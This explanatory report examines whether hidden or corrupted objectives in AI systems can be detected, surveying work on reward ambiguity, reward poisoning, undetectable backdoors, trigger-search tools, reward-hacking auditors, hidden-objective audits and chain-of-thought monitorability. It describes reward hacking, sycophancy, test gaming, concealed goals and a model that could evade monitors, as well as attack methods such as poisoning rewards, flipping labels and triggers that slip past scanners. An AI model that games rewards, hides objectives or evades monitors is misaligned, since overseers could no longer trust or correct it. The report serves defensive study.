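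Shaping doesn't affect the choice because it adds each page's potential when the reader arrives and subtracts it when the reader leaves. Over a whole visit, only the starting page's potential is left, which is the same for every route. The cancellation doesn't depend on how likely the reader is to reach any page, so it holds under any dynamics. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell with the 1999 proof that shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

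### Optimal and Boltzmann-rational systems

How much ambiguity remains depends on how the system chooses its actions. An optimal system always takes one of the best actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer who sees all the best actions in every state can narrow the reward down only to the functions that make those same actions best. The observer can't tell how much better those actions are or how the other actions rank.

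Suppose the service can now choose from three articles worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. It always shows the first. A service whose reward made them worth 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 would do the same. If an editor then withdraws the first article, the service shows the second under the original reward and the third under the other. An intruder could have raised the third article's value long before, and none of the service's earlier choices would have revealed the change.

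A Boltzmann-rational system is more revealing because it sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are. It chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to

e^(β × A(s, a)),

where A(s, a) is the value of the action minus the value of the best one, and β controls how strongly the system prefers better actions. With β = 10, the service would show the three articles about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time. If the second and third articles swapped values, their frequencies would swap too, and an observer would notice.

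For systems of this kind, the remaining ambiguity consists of potential shaping and what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's different outcomes but keeps their average the same.

Suppose showing article A earns a reward of 0.6 whatever the reader does next. After article B, half of all readers stay on the site and half leave. One reward function gives 1 if B's reader stays and 0 if the reader leaves, and another does the reverse. If scoring stops there, B earns 0.5 on average under both, so the service behaves exactly the same, even though the second function rewards it for driving readers away.

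A trustworthy reward log would make this difference obvious, because it would show a 1 beside each reader who left. The argument applies to records that show only what the system did and what happened next.

### When the environment changes

A hidden difference of this kind is harmless while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. An observer who correctly infers a reward from a Boltzmann-rational system will therefore get the right policy ranking for that environment, even if the inferred reward differs from the real one.

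Suppose that after a redesign of the site, 80% of B's readers stay. Under the reward for staying, B is now worth 0.8, so a service that keeps learning will switch from A to B. Under the reward for leaving, B is worth only 0.2, so the service will stay with A. The two objectives were indistinguishable before the redesign but now lead to opposite choices. A service that had stopped learning would keep behaving as before under either reward until someone retrained it.

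For a system that keeps learning from the same reward, the table shows when each kind of hidden difference can change which action is best.

| Difference between the rewards | If the dynamics change | If the discount changes |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication by a positive number | No effect | No effect |
| Potential shaping | No effect | Can change the best action |
| S′-redistribution | Can change the best action | No effect if only the discount changes |
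| Any change that keeps the same actions best | Can change the best action | Can change the best action |

If an engineer lowers the discount in the sport and politics example from 0.9 to 0.5, sport is worth 0.5 and politics 0.6 under the original reward, so the service switches to politics. Under the shaped rewards, which were calculated for the old discount, sport is still worth 0.9 and politics 0.6, so the service keeps choosing sport. Potential shaping is therefore harmless under any dynamics only if the discount stays the same.

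Skalse and Abate prove that a small change in the environment can cause a large disagreement. Suppose the reward function gives 25.5 when B's reader stays and −24.5 when the reader leaves. If half of the readers stay, B is worth 0.5, as before. If the share who stay rises to 51%, B is worth 1.0 and overtakes A. More extreme rewards can give B any value after the change.

An operator may be able to rule out this worst case. If the operator knows that every reward lies between 0 and 1, the same rise to 51% can raise B's value only to 0.51. Skalse and colleagues also point out that their version of the result requires a reward that can vary with the next state. If a program assigns the reward for showing an article before anyone knows what the reader will do, S′-redistribution can't hide anything.

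Getting the third assumption wrong can also mislead the observer. If a system is Boltzmann-rational, an observer who assumes this but uses the wrong value of β will still infer the correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that no other mistake about such a system's behaviour always leaves the inferred ranking correct. Real systems may not follow the Boltzmann formula closely. A trained model may be good at some tasks and poor at others, and an observer could wrongly infer that its objective gives little weight to the tasks it does poorly.

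### Comparing two reward functions directly

An operator who has both an approved reward function and a suspect one can compare them directly instead of inferring anything from behaviour. But subtracting one set of rewards from the other can mislead. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a large difference without changing the ranking of policies, while reversing the signs reverses the ranking but produces only a small difference if all the rewards are tiny.

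Skalse and Abate describe STARC metrics, a family of measures that avoid this problem. The calculation first converts each reward function to a standard form, which removes differences due to potential shaping or S′-redistribution. It then rescales both to the same size and measures the distance between them. A distance of 0 means the two functions rank every policy in the same order. A small distance limits how much reward the operator could lose by training on the wrong one.

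A hash comparison would flag any edit to the reward code, even a harmless one. A STARC metric could help the operator judge how serious the edit is, but it applies to only one environment at a time. In the example of article B, the distance between the reward for staying and the reward for leaving is 0 before the redesign and greater than 0 afterwards. An operator who had calculated the distance only for the old site would have approved a reward for driving readers away, so the calculation is worth repeating for other conditions the system might plausibly meet.

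An operator who has only the system's behaviour can also reduce the ambiguity by combining data from several environments, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. Before the redesign, for instance, the operator could train a copy of the news service on simulated readers, 80% of whom stay after article B. If the copy still preferred A, that would rule out the reward for staying. Each test rules out only the objectives that would have produced different behaviour in it, so an objective that affects behaviour only on some rare input cannot be ruled out until a test includes that input.

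## Can a changed objective stay invisible until a particular input arrives?

An operator who waits for a rare trigger to appear in the logs may wait a long time. If one request in a million contains the trigger, independently of the others, the formula for spot checks on rewards gives about a 9.5% chance that 100,000 logged requests include it. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3 million requests, and a team that read 1,000 a day would need more than eight years to read them all. If only the attacker knows the trigger and hasn't used it yet, even a complete review of the logs won't find it.

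Even if the sample includes a triggered request, somebody has to notice that the answer is wrong. A program with a planted flaw looks much like one with an accidental flaw. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that, even when auditors knew what activated the behaviour, fixed black-box tests never exposed language models trained to favour one politician unless the auditors knew which politician.

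### Rewards altered only when the trigger is present

Suppose an attacker changes the news service's rewards only on visits with an unusual browser setting, so that B always earns 1 on those visits and A always earns 0. If the service takes browser settings into account, it will learn to show B on those visits. The rewards on all other visits are genuine, so it will still learn to show A there.

In tasks with several steps, a false reward in one situation can also change the value of the steps that lead to it, and ordinary behaviour may suffer. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove in *SleeperNets* that an attacker can avoid this by changing the rewards so that every policy keeps its original value in ordinary situations. The best ordinary policy therefore stays the best, but when the trigger is present, the best policy takes the attacker's chosen action. They also prove that cruder attacks can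 fail or damage ordinary performance, which an operator might notice.

The proof assumes that triggered situations never arise in the ordinary task. The attacker also needs enough control over training to alter both what the system observes and the rewards it receives. Rathbun and colleagues planted backdoors in six simulated environments, including driving and stock trading, by altering less than 0.05% of the training steps, and the systems maintained their ordinary performance.

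Such a small share barely affects the average reward. If the normal click rate is 5%, setting 0.05% of the rewards to 1 raises the average to only about 5.05%. Detecting that change takes nearly six million observations at one false alarm per million, according to the formula for the fastest possible alarm. An operator who grouped the rewards by browser setting would find the problem much sooner, because B's click rate on the altered visits would be 100%. But the operator may not know which features to group by, since the log may record hundreds for each visit and the trigger may combine several.

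### What "undetectable" means

Testers can look for a backdoor before a triggering request arrives, either by sending inputs they choose or by reading the model's weights. Cryptographers have studied whether either method must eventually expose the backdoor, and their answer depends on a precise definition.

Suppose a tester receives one model, which comes either from honest training or from a procedure that plants a backdoor. The tester's advantage is

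| P(alarm if backdoored) − P(alarm if honest) |.

A test that raises an alarm equally often in both cases has an advantage of 0, and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The two kinds of model are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by every such power.

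In the result that Moya and colleagues proved about verifiers, the records were identical, so no amount of computing could help. Here, the models may differ, but finding the difference would take an impractical amount of computing. That claim assumes that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, as the security of encryption does. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but many people have tried to break them and failed.

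### Testing a model from outside

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a contractor to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of past applications. But a dishonest contractor could keep a secret key that lets its holder get any application approved by making a small change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested.

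They prove that a contractor can do this to any classifier, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. Without the key, an efficient tester who can only send queries cannot find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree, even with both models available to compare. The backdoored model is therefore about as accurate as the original, and no practical benchmark can distinguish them.

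The bank also learns little from catching one fraudulent application. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone who has seen many triggered inputs still can't make a new one without the key. The bank could block the applications it knows about, but the contractor could produce more. Further training may not remove the backdoor either, because the contractor can build one that survives it.

### Reading the weights

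The guarantee about queries doesn't extend to a tester who can read the model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues proved separate white-box results for two simple kinds of model. Three later papers cover larger models: *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026).

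| White-box result | Models it covers | Assumptions behind the undetectability |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Models that learn from random Fourier features (randomly chosen wave-like functions of the input) | A problem called continuous learning with errors is hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Random networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks that the developer obfuscates before release, and language models | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist; for language models, a steganographic function is also available |
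| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers, compared with copies that have random noise in their weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep feedforward networks that meet three conditions | None |

In Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box results, the contractor runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the program's random numbers. The backdoor stays hidden even if the client sees those numbers. Repeating the training run from its records would therefore produce the same backdoored model and appear to confirm that nothing was wrong. The client could prevent this particular attack by supplying the random numbers. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that, in the version for random Fourier features, people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively.

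Kalavasis and colleagues' result holds for any training method, but the developer must then obfuscate the model, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. Honest developers must do this too, or the obfuscation itself would be suspicious. The result doesn't cover a company that publishes ordinary weights. For language models, the attacker also needs steganography, a way to hide a message in normal-looking text. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and the obfuscation they require is still far too slow for practical use.

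Choudhary and colleagues' result is closer to practice because it covers standard image classifiers, including vision transformers. It assumes that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that no efficient test can tell pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more along a hidden direction involving only a few coordinates. In their experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 over guessing.

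Choudhary and colleagues prove that testers can't distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise in its weights, but they don't claim that it looks like the original file. A user with the original publisher's hash would see that somebody had changed the file, though not whether the change was harmful. The attack also lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.5 to about 8 points, and a user who knew the original accuracy might notice the larger losses.

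Bogdanov and colleagues' result is stronger because it limits every possible test, however much computing it uses. It holds when the network's first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, any test's advantage over chance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. Compressing 10,000 numbers to 100 gives a limit of about 0.1, so a test might still do slightly better than chance.

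This backdoor makes two very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, which could cause an image-matching system to accept the wrong image. It doesn't switch the model to a second objective. Networks of this type without a backdoor also have such pairs of inputs, so finding a pair wouldn't prove that anybody had planted it. Only the claim that people without the key can't find the pairs efficiently depends on a cryptographic assumption.

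Goldwasser and colleagues suggest trying to neutralise backdoors without detecting them. One method is to add random noise to every input, so that an attacker's small, carefully chosen change no longer has its intended effect. The defender needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan for it. Too much noise would make the model useless on normal inputs.

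### No detector works against every attack

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), by Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, describes another limit on detection, one that doesn't rely on cryptography. An attacker replaces some of the training examples, and the detector receives the trained model and some clean examples. The detector must decide whether an attack took place without knowing what kind to expect, and random guessing would get this wrong half the time.

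They prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than a coin toss against some combination of clean data and attack. This holds even for a detector that sees the whole training set and knows exactly how clean examples are distributed. If there are K possible examples and K is large, a detector whose error rate never exceeds α needs a training set of at least roughly

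√( β × K × ln(1/(2α)) )

examples. Here β measures how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for complete overlap.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean examples are spread evenly over K possibilities, and the attacker draws from a secretly chosen tenth of them. If the detector doesn't know which tenth, the only clue is that examples repeat more often than clean ones would. Repeats become likely only when the dataset has around √(K/10) examples, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

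With ten yes-or-no features, K is 1,024. If β is 0.1 and the permitted error rate is 5%, the formula gives a minimum of about 15 examples, so the theorem doesn't rule out a universal detector here. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, the minimum has 944 digits.

That figure describes a worst case, because the theorem allows clean data to have any distribution. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, and real attackers don't use every possible attack. If designers knew which tenth of the possibilities the attacker uses, their detector could check whether too many examples fall in it. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific cases, and conclude that every detector must rely on some assumption about the attacker, whether or not its designers state it. They also criticise the fact that almost all published defences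 are tested only on backdoored models, which leaves the false-alarm rate unknown.

### Does poisoning produce such backdoors?

These theorems prove that some hidden changes are possible, but not that corrupting rewards or labels will produce one. In the cryptographic results, the attacker trains the model, chooses its random numbers or edits its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that a tester with white-box access could probably detect data poisoning.

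Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 examples labelled "trigger" or "no trigger" to teach a model to recognise a trigger. A defender with 1,000 similar labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger equally well. If no efficient method can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from examples, the attacker's training can't learn it either. The proof also covers poisoned preference comparisons, as in Rando and Tramèr's attack, but not an intruder who writes a rule directly into the weights.

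Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. Under one rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a single secret position was large enough. The attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new sequences correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Under that rule, both sides' models scored about 50%, which is chance, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

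The defender in this argument already has labelled examples of the trigger, which an operator with normal-looking logs does not. At one trigger per million requests, collecting 1,000 examples would take about a billion requests, and someone would have to identify the right ones. Kaneko's theorem also concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It removes the attacker's cryptographic protection, but the defender still has to find enough examples of the trigger.

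Kaneko's experiments suggest that an existing search method can sometimes supply the examples a defender needs to learn the trigger rule. When the trigger required up to eight particular strings to appear together, the defender could learn the rule from the search's examples, but often needed about three times as many as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The defender also knew exactly what the bad response looked like, which made the search easier.

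### Searching for inputs that cause failure

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for triggers in systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the trigger may be a sequence of events. The search doesn't require access to the weights. In one test, two simulated robots race to a goal, and a particular series of movements by the opponent makes the backdoored robot fail.

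The search runs in a simulator and controls the opponent. It tries sequences of movements, measures how much reward the suspect robot loses, and then tries more variations of the most damaging sequences. This is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that game-playing programs also use. The search then replays each candidate sequence to check that the failure happens reliably.

Chen and colleagues ran each method 500 times, with up to 1,000 simulated episodes per run. The table gives the average share of runs that found at least one working trigger. PolicyCleanse is an earlier method that trains a second system to look for triggers. The last three rows come from a simulated mobile phone network, with backdoors that differ in how readily they respond to their triggers.

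| Simulated task | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race between human-shaped robots | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Race between four-legged robots | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor nearly always responds | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Phone network, backdoor sometimes responds | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Phone network, backdoor rarely responds | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

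The method found no triggers in systems without a backdoor, so its high detection rates didn't come from flagging every system. Random search did well only with the four-legged robots, perhaps because they have fewer ways to move and random movements sometimes triggered the backdoor.

The operator can use a trigger found by the search to protect the system without retraining it. When an opponent's movement resembles a known trigger, a planner looks a few steps ahead and may replace the system's next action. This raised the human-shaped robot's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. An untampered robot won 47.0% of its races under the same conditions.

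Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss rare triggers. The search finds triggers by moving from small losses of reward towards larger ones, so it would have little to guide it towards a trigger that has no effect until every part is in place. Goldwasser and colleagues' black-box backdoor is an extreme case, because no efficient search can find it.

The search also needs a simulator and a reliable measure of failure. By default, it looks for inputs that lower the system's reward. If an attacker has changed the reward function so that the harmful action earns a high reward, the search will count that action as a success and move on to other inputs. An operator who suspects the reward has been changed therefore has to define failure without using it, for example as a robot falling over or a phone losing its connection. Chen and colleagues' method allows for this.

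## Does examining the model's internals settle the matter?

Someone who has a model's weights can study how it produces an answer as well as the answer itself. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. An inspector can record these and rerun the model with some of them changed. If a reward model gives a polite refusal a high score, the activations might show whether the refusal or the politeness raised the score, which the score alone doesn't show.

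RLHF involves two models that an operator can inspect. The reward model defines the training objective, and a fault there may be visible before any language model has learned from it. The policy contains what was learned in training, and a company that bought a finished model may have only the policy to inspect.

### Features inside a reward model

Activations are hard to interpret directly because a single number can help represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network, makes them easier to interpret. It learns to represent each list of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the list from that combination. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to respond to one recognisable subject, such as insults or data privacy.

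Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied this method to reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 comparisons of safer and less safe answers. Their dictionary had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They added up each feature's activity on the preferred answers (h⁺) and on the rejected ones (h⁻), then calculated

contrast = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

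where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. C stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02.

GPT-4o rated the features with the strongest contrast for their relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 with the top rating. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's ratings for over 80% of a random sample of 500 features. The descriptions are still rough. The feature with the strongest contrast was more active on preferred answers, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harmful or discriminatory material. The feature may respond to the subject, which a refusal also mentions.

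A feature that is active when the reward model gives a high score may not have caused that score. To check one feature, Shi and colleagues multiplied its activity by five. The scores of preferred answers rose by 1.04 points on average in 20 safety comparisons and by 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat comparisons, so the reward model seemed to use the feature when scoring answers for safety. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes language models that switch to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the switch, so checks like Shi and colleagues' are necessary.

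Shi and colleagues also used the 32 features to look for bad training data. They scored each comparison by how much more safety-related activity the preferred answer produced than the rejected one. After they removed the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons and retrained the smaller reward model, its accuracy on a safety benchmark rose from 92.3% to 94.2%. Removing a random 4% instead raised it to 93.0%. The larger model improved from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing more data did not improve either model further.

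These tests used ordinary data, so they don't measure how well the method finds labels that an attacker has flipped. In principle the method should help, because swapping the preferred and rejected answers reverses the sign of the score, so a clear safety example with a flipped label would drop to the bottom of the list. But the features come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons, so they might be misleading too if enough of those comparisons were corrupt.

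The scores could also help an attacker who can read the reward model and flip labels. Flipping the 0.5% of labels with the highest scores cut the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3% to 83.1%, while flipping the same number at random did no harm. With 5% flipped, safety accuracy fell to 71.8%, but accuracy on ordinary chat rose from 89.4% to 91.3%, so an operator who tested only chat would have approved the corrupted model.

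### Telling exploits from good answers

Activations can also help identify exploits, the bad answers that earn high rewards in reward hacking. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a detector for such answers by setting two models against each other. The Hacker, a language model, learns to earn high rewards without being caught. The Auditor, a small classifier, reads the reward model's activations just before they become a score and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good.

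The Auditor learns what good answers look like from answers that people preferred, which the researchers also checked against separate measures of quality. The researchers take its examples of exploits from the Hacker, selecting answers that receive a higher reward than the preferred answer but whose activations differ from the rejected answer's in an unusual direction. The Auditor also trains on new exploits as the Hacker finds them.

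The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on the adjusted reward

R × A^γ,

where R is the original reward and γ sets the severity. With γ = 2, an answer with a reward of 0.91 and an A of 0.89 keeps a reward of 0.72. An exploit with a reward of 0.89 and an A of 0.21 keeps only 0.04.

Those figures are averages from a test on 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with rewards above 0.85. The average rewards barely differed, at 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, which read only the text, gave the good answers an average of 0.78 and the exploits 0.34. The Auditor separated the two groups better than GPT-4 did, so the reward model's activations contained evidence of the exploits that was missing from its final score.

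The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks, where lower figures are better. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing code tests without solving the problem.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
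| PPO with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The fourth row is the most useful comparison because that method uses the same Hacker but no Auditor. Four other published defences also did worse than the Auditor on all three measures. The Auditor had little effect on quality. Helpfulness scored 78.6, compared with 79.2 under ordinary PPO, and the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%.

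The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers, depending on the task and the kind of mistake. That is accurate enough for adjusting rewards, since most good answers keep most of their reward. The Auditor would be less useful as an alarm. If 10 answers in 1,000 were exploits and the error rate was 7%, it would flag about 9 exploits and 69 good answers.

Its accuracy also depends on which exploits it was trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect padded answers fairly well, and one trained on padded answers could detect sycophancy, with scores of 0.75 to 0.77 (0.5 is chance). When either the training or the test involved gaming code, the score for a new kind of exploit fell to between 0.55 and 0.62.

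Corrupted preference labels would be a harder problem, because the Auditor learns what "good" means partly from those labels. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies. Their separate quality checks supplied outside information about which answers were right. Moya and colleagues proved that without such information, no monitor can be guaranteed to identify accepted errors, even if it can read the model's weights.

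### Auditing a policy for a hidden objective

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a finished policy. They trained a language model to exploit systematic biases in reward models while concealing that it did so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). One bias was towards an unusual naming style in Python code. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three of them received the model's weights and a sample of its training data.

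Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which is a strong result because they started with no idea what was wrong. But the teams that had the model's weights also had its training data, so the success rate doesn't show how much examining the internals contributed. The auditors also knew they were taking part in a test, whereas an operator with an ordinary model may not suspect anything.

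*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that human auditors can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, and that expert auditors are hard to recruit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the people with an AI agent and used 56 models instead of one. They started with Llama 3.3 70B and implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from disclosing the behaviours.

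The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if at least one was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box methods that used a helper model to write many varied prompts at once:

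- Text completion, in which the suspect model continues plain text outside the chat format, succeeded 58.0% of the time.
- User sampling, in which the model writes what a user might say next, succeeded 53.2% of the time.
- Prefilling, in which the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer, succeeded 51.6% of the time.

White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools did 3 to 4 points worse than chat. One tool, which altered the activations to make models more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

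A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent doesn't use. Tools that did well when tested alone often failed to improve the agent's results, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, an obvious clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The gap affected black-box tools too. Without the helper model, the agent didn't try text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available.

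An investigator with access to the weights can still send prompts, so the access can't reduce the information available. But the investigator has to guess correctly from that information, and reading a long list of features can take time away from a better method. White-box tools did sometimes help. In one set of 16 investigations of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, investigators found the behaviour once using chat, eight times using the sparse autoencoder, and 14 times using another white-box tool, which describes activations in words. But they found it 15 times using each of two of the black-box tools.

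Other evidence favours white-box access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Jordan Taylor and others in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. A more capable agent might also make better use of white-box tools than Haiku 4.5 did.

The AuditBench models learned their hidden behaviours from documents and conversations. Such narrow training may leave clearer traces than a long period of training on corrupt rewards, so the effects of poisoned rewards may be harder to detect. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

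### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

An audit that relies on ordinary prompts may never include a backdoor's trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. The scanner needs the model's files but no training data, clean copy of the model or further training.

The scanner relies on the tendency of language models to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens. It then collects strings that recur in the output and places each one before ordinary questions, looking for three signs:

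- The model processes the string almost separately from the question. The scanner measures this through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones.
- The model's choice of next token becomes less random, since a backdoor often leads to one particular response.
- The answer becomes very different from the model's normal answer to the same question.

The scanner keeps the ten strings with the strongest signs and raises an alarm if any of them changes the model's answers enough. It doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

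Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that made the model write insecure code. In the misses, the trigger was either missing from the list of candidates or ranked outside the top ten. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

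Searching for possible triggers requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, but the final step, testing each candidate, may. To test for a backdoor that produces insecure code, the researchers counted security flaws in the model's programs with and without each candidate string. Someone looking for a backdoor that promoted one company would need a different measure.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists other limits. The scanner can't test a model available only through an API, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss some kinds of trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and that they mainly studied fixed-text triggers. Some dormant backdoors therefore pass existing scanners, as the theorems on white-box detection suggest.

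A different backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) responded to users obsessed with a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. This tested only whether triggers leak, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but a trigger that rarely appears in the output is unlikely to stand out as a recurring string.

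All the backdoors in Microsoft's tests came from supervised fine-tuning on planted examples. An attacker who corrupts only the rewards may leave no planted text for the model to memorise, so the scanner's results may not apply to poisoned rewards.

An operator who already knows what the bad behaviour looks like can try to work backwards to its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They adjusted the model's activations until it misbehaved, then used sparse autoencoder features to interpret the adjustment. The method recovered triggers in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.

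### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An operator can read this text more easily than activations. If a model writes that it will edit the tests because it can't fix the program, the operator can see a problem they would miss by looking only at the passing grade.

The absence of such a statement is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how often bad behaviour shows up in the reasoning. Suppose 1 answer in 100 involves cheating and the reasoning behind honest answers never looks suspicious. If 90% of the cheating shows up in the reasoning, an answer with clean reasoning has about a 0.1% chance of being a cheat. If only 40% shows up, the chance is about 0.6%, not much lower than the 1% chance before anyone read the reasoning.

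OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI found the decrease in standard tests, and also ran tests that gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

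OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them, so it doesn't show that the model tends to do so on its own. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and therefore suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. All these results come from OpenAI, which makes the model.

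Poisoned rewards could still affect tasks that need little reasoning. A model can choose a favoured company's product or mention a goblin without working anything out first. Written reasoning is also part of the model's output, so corrupt rewards can change it as well as the answers. A model might give a plausible justification for a choice that training had taught it to make for another reason.

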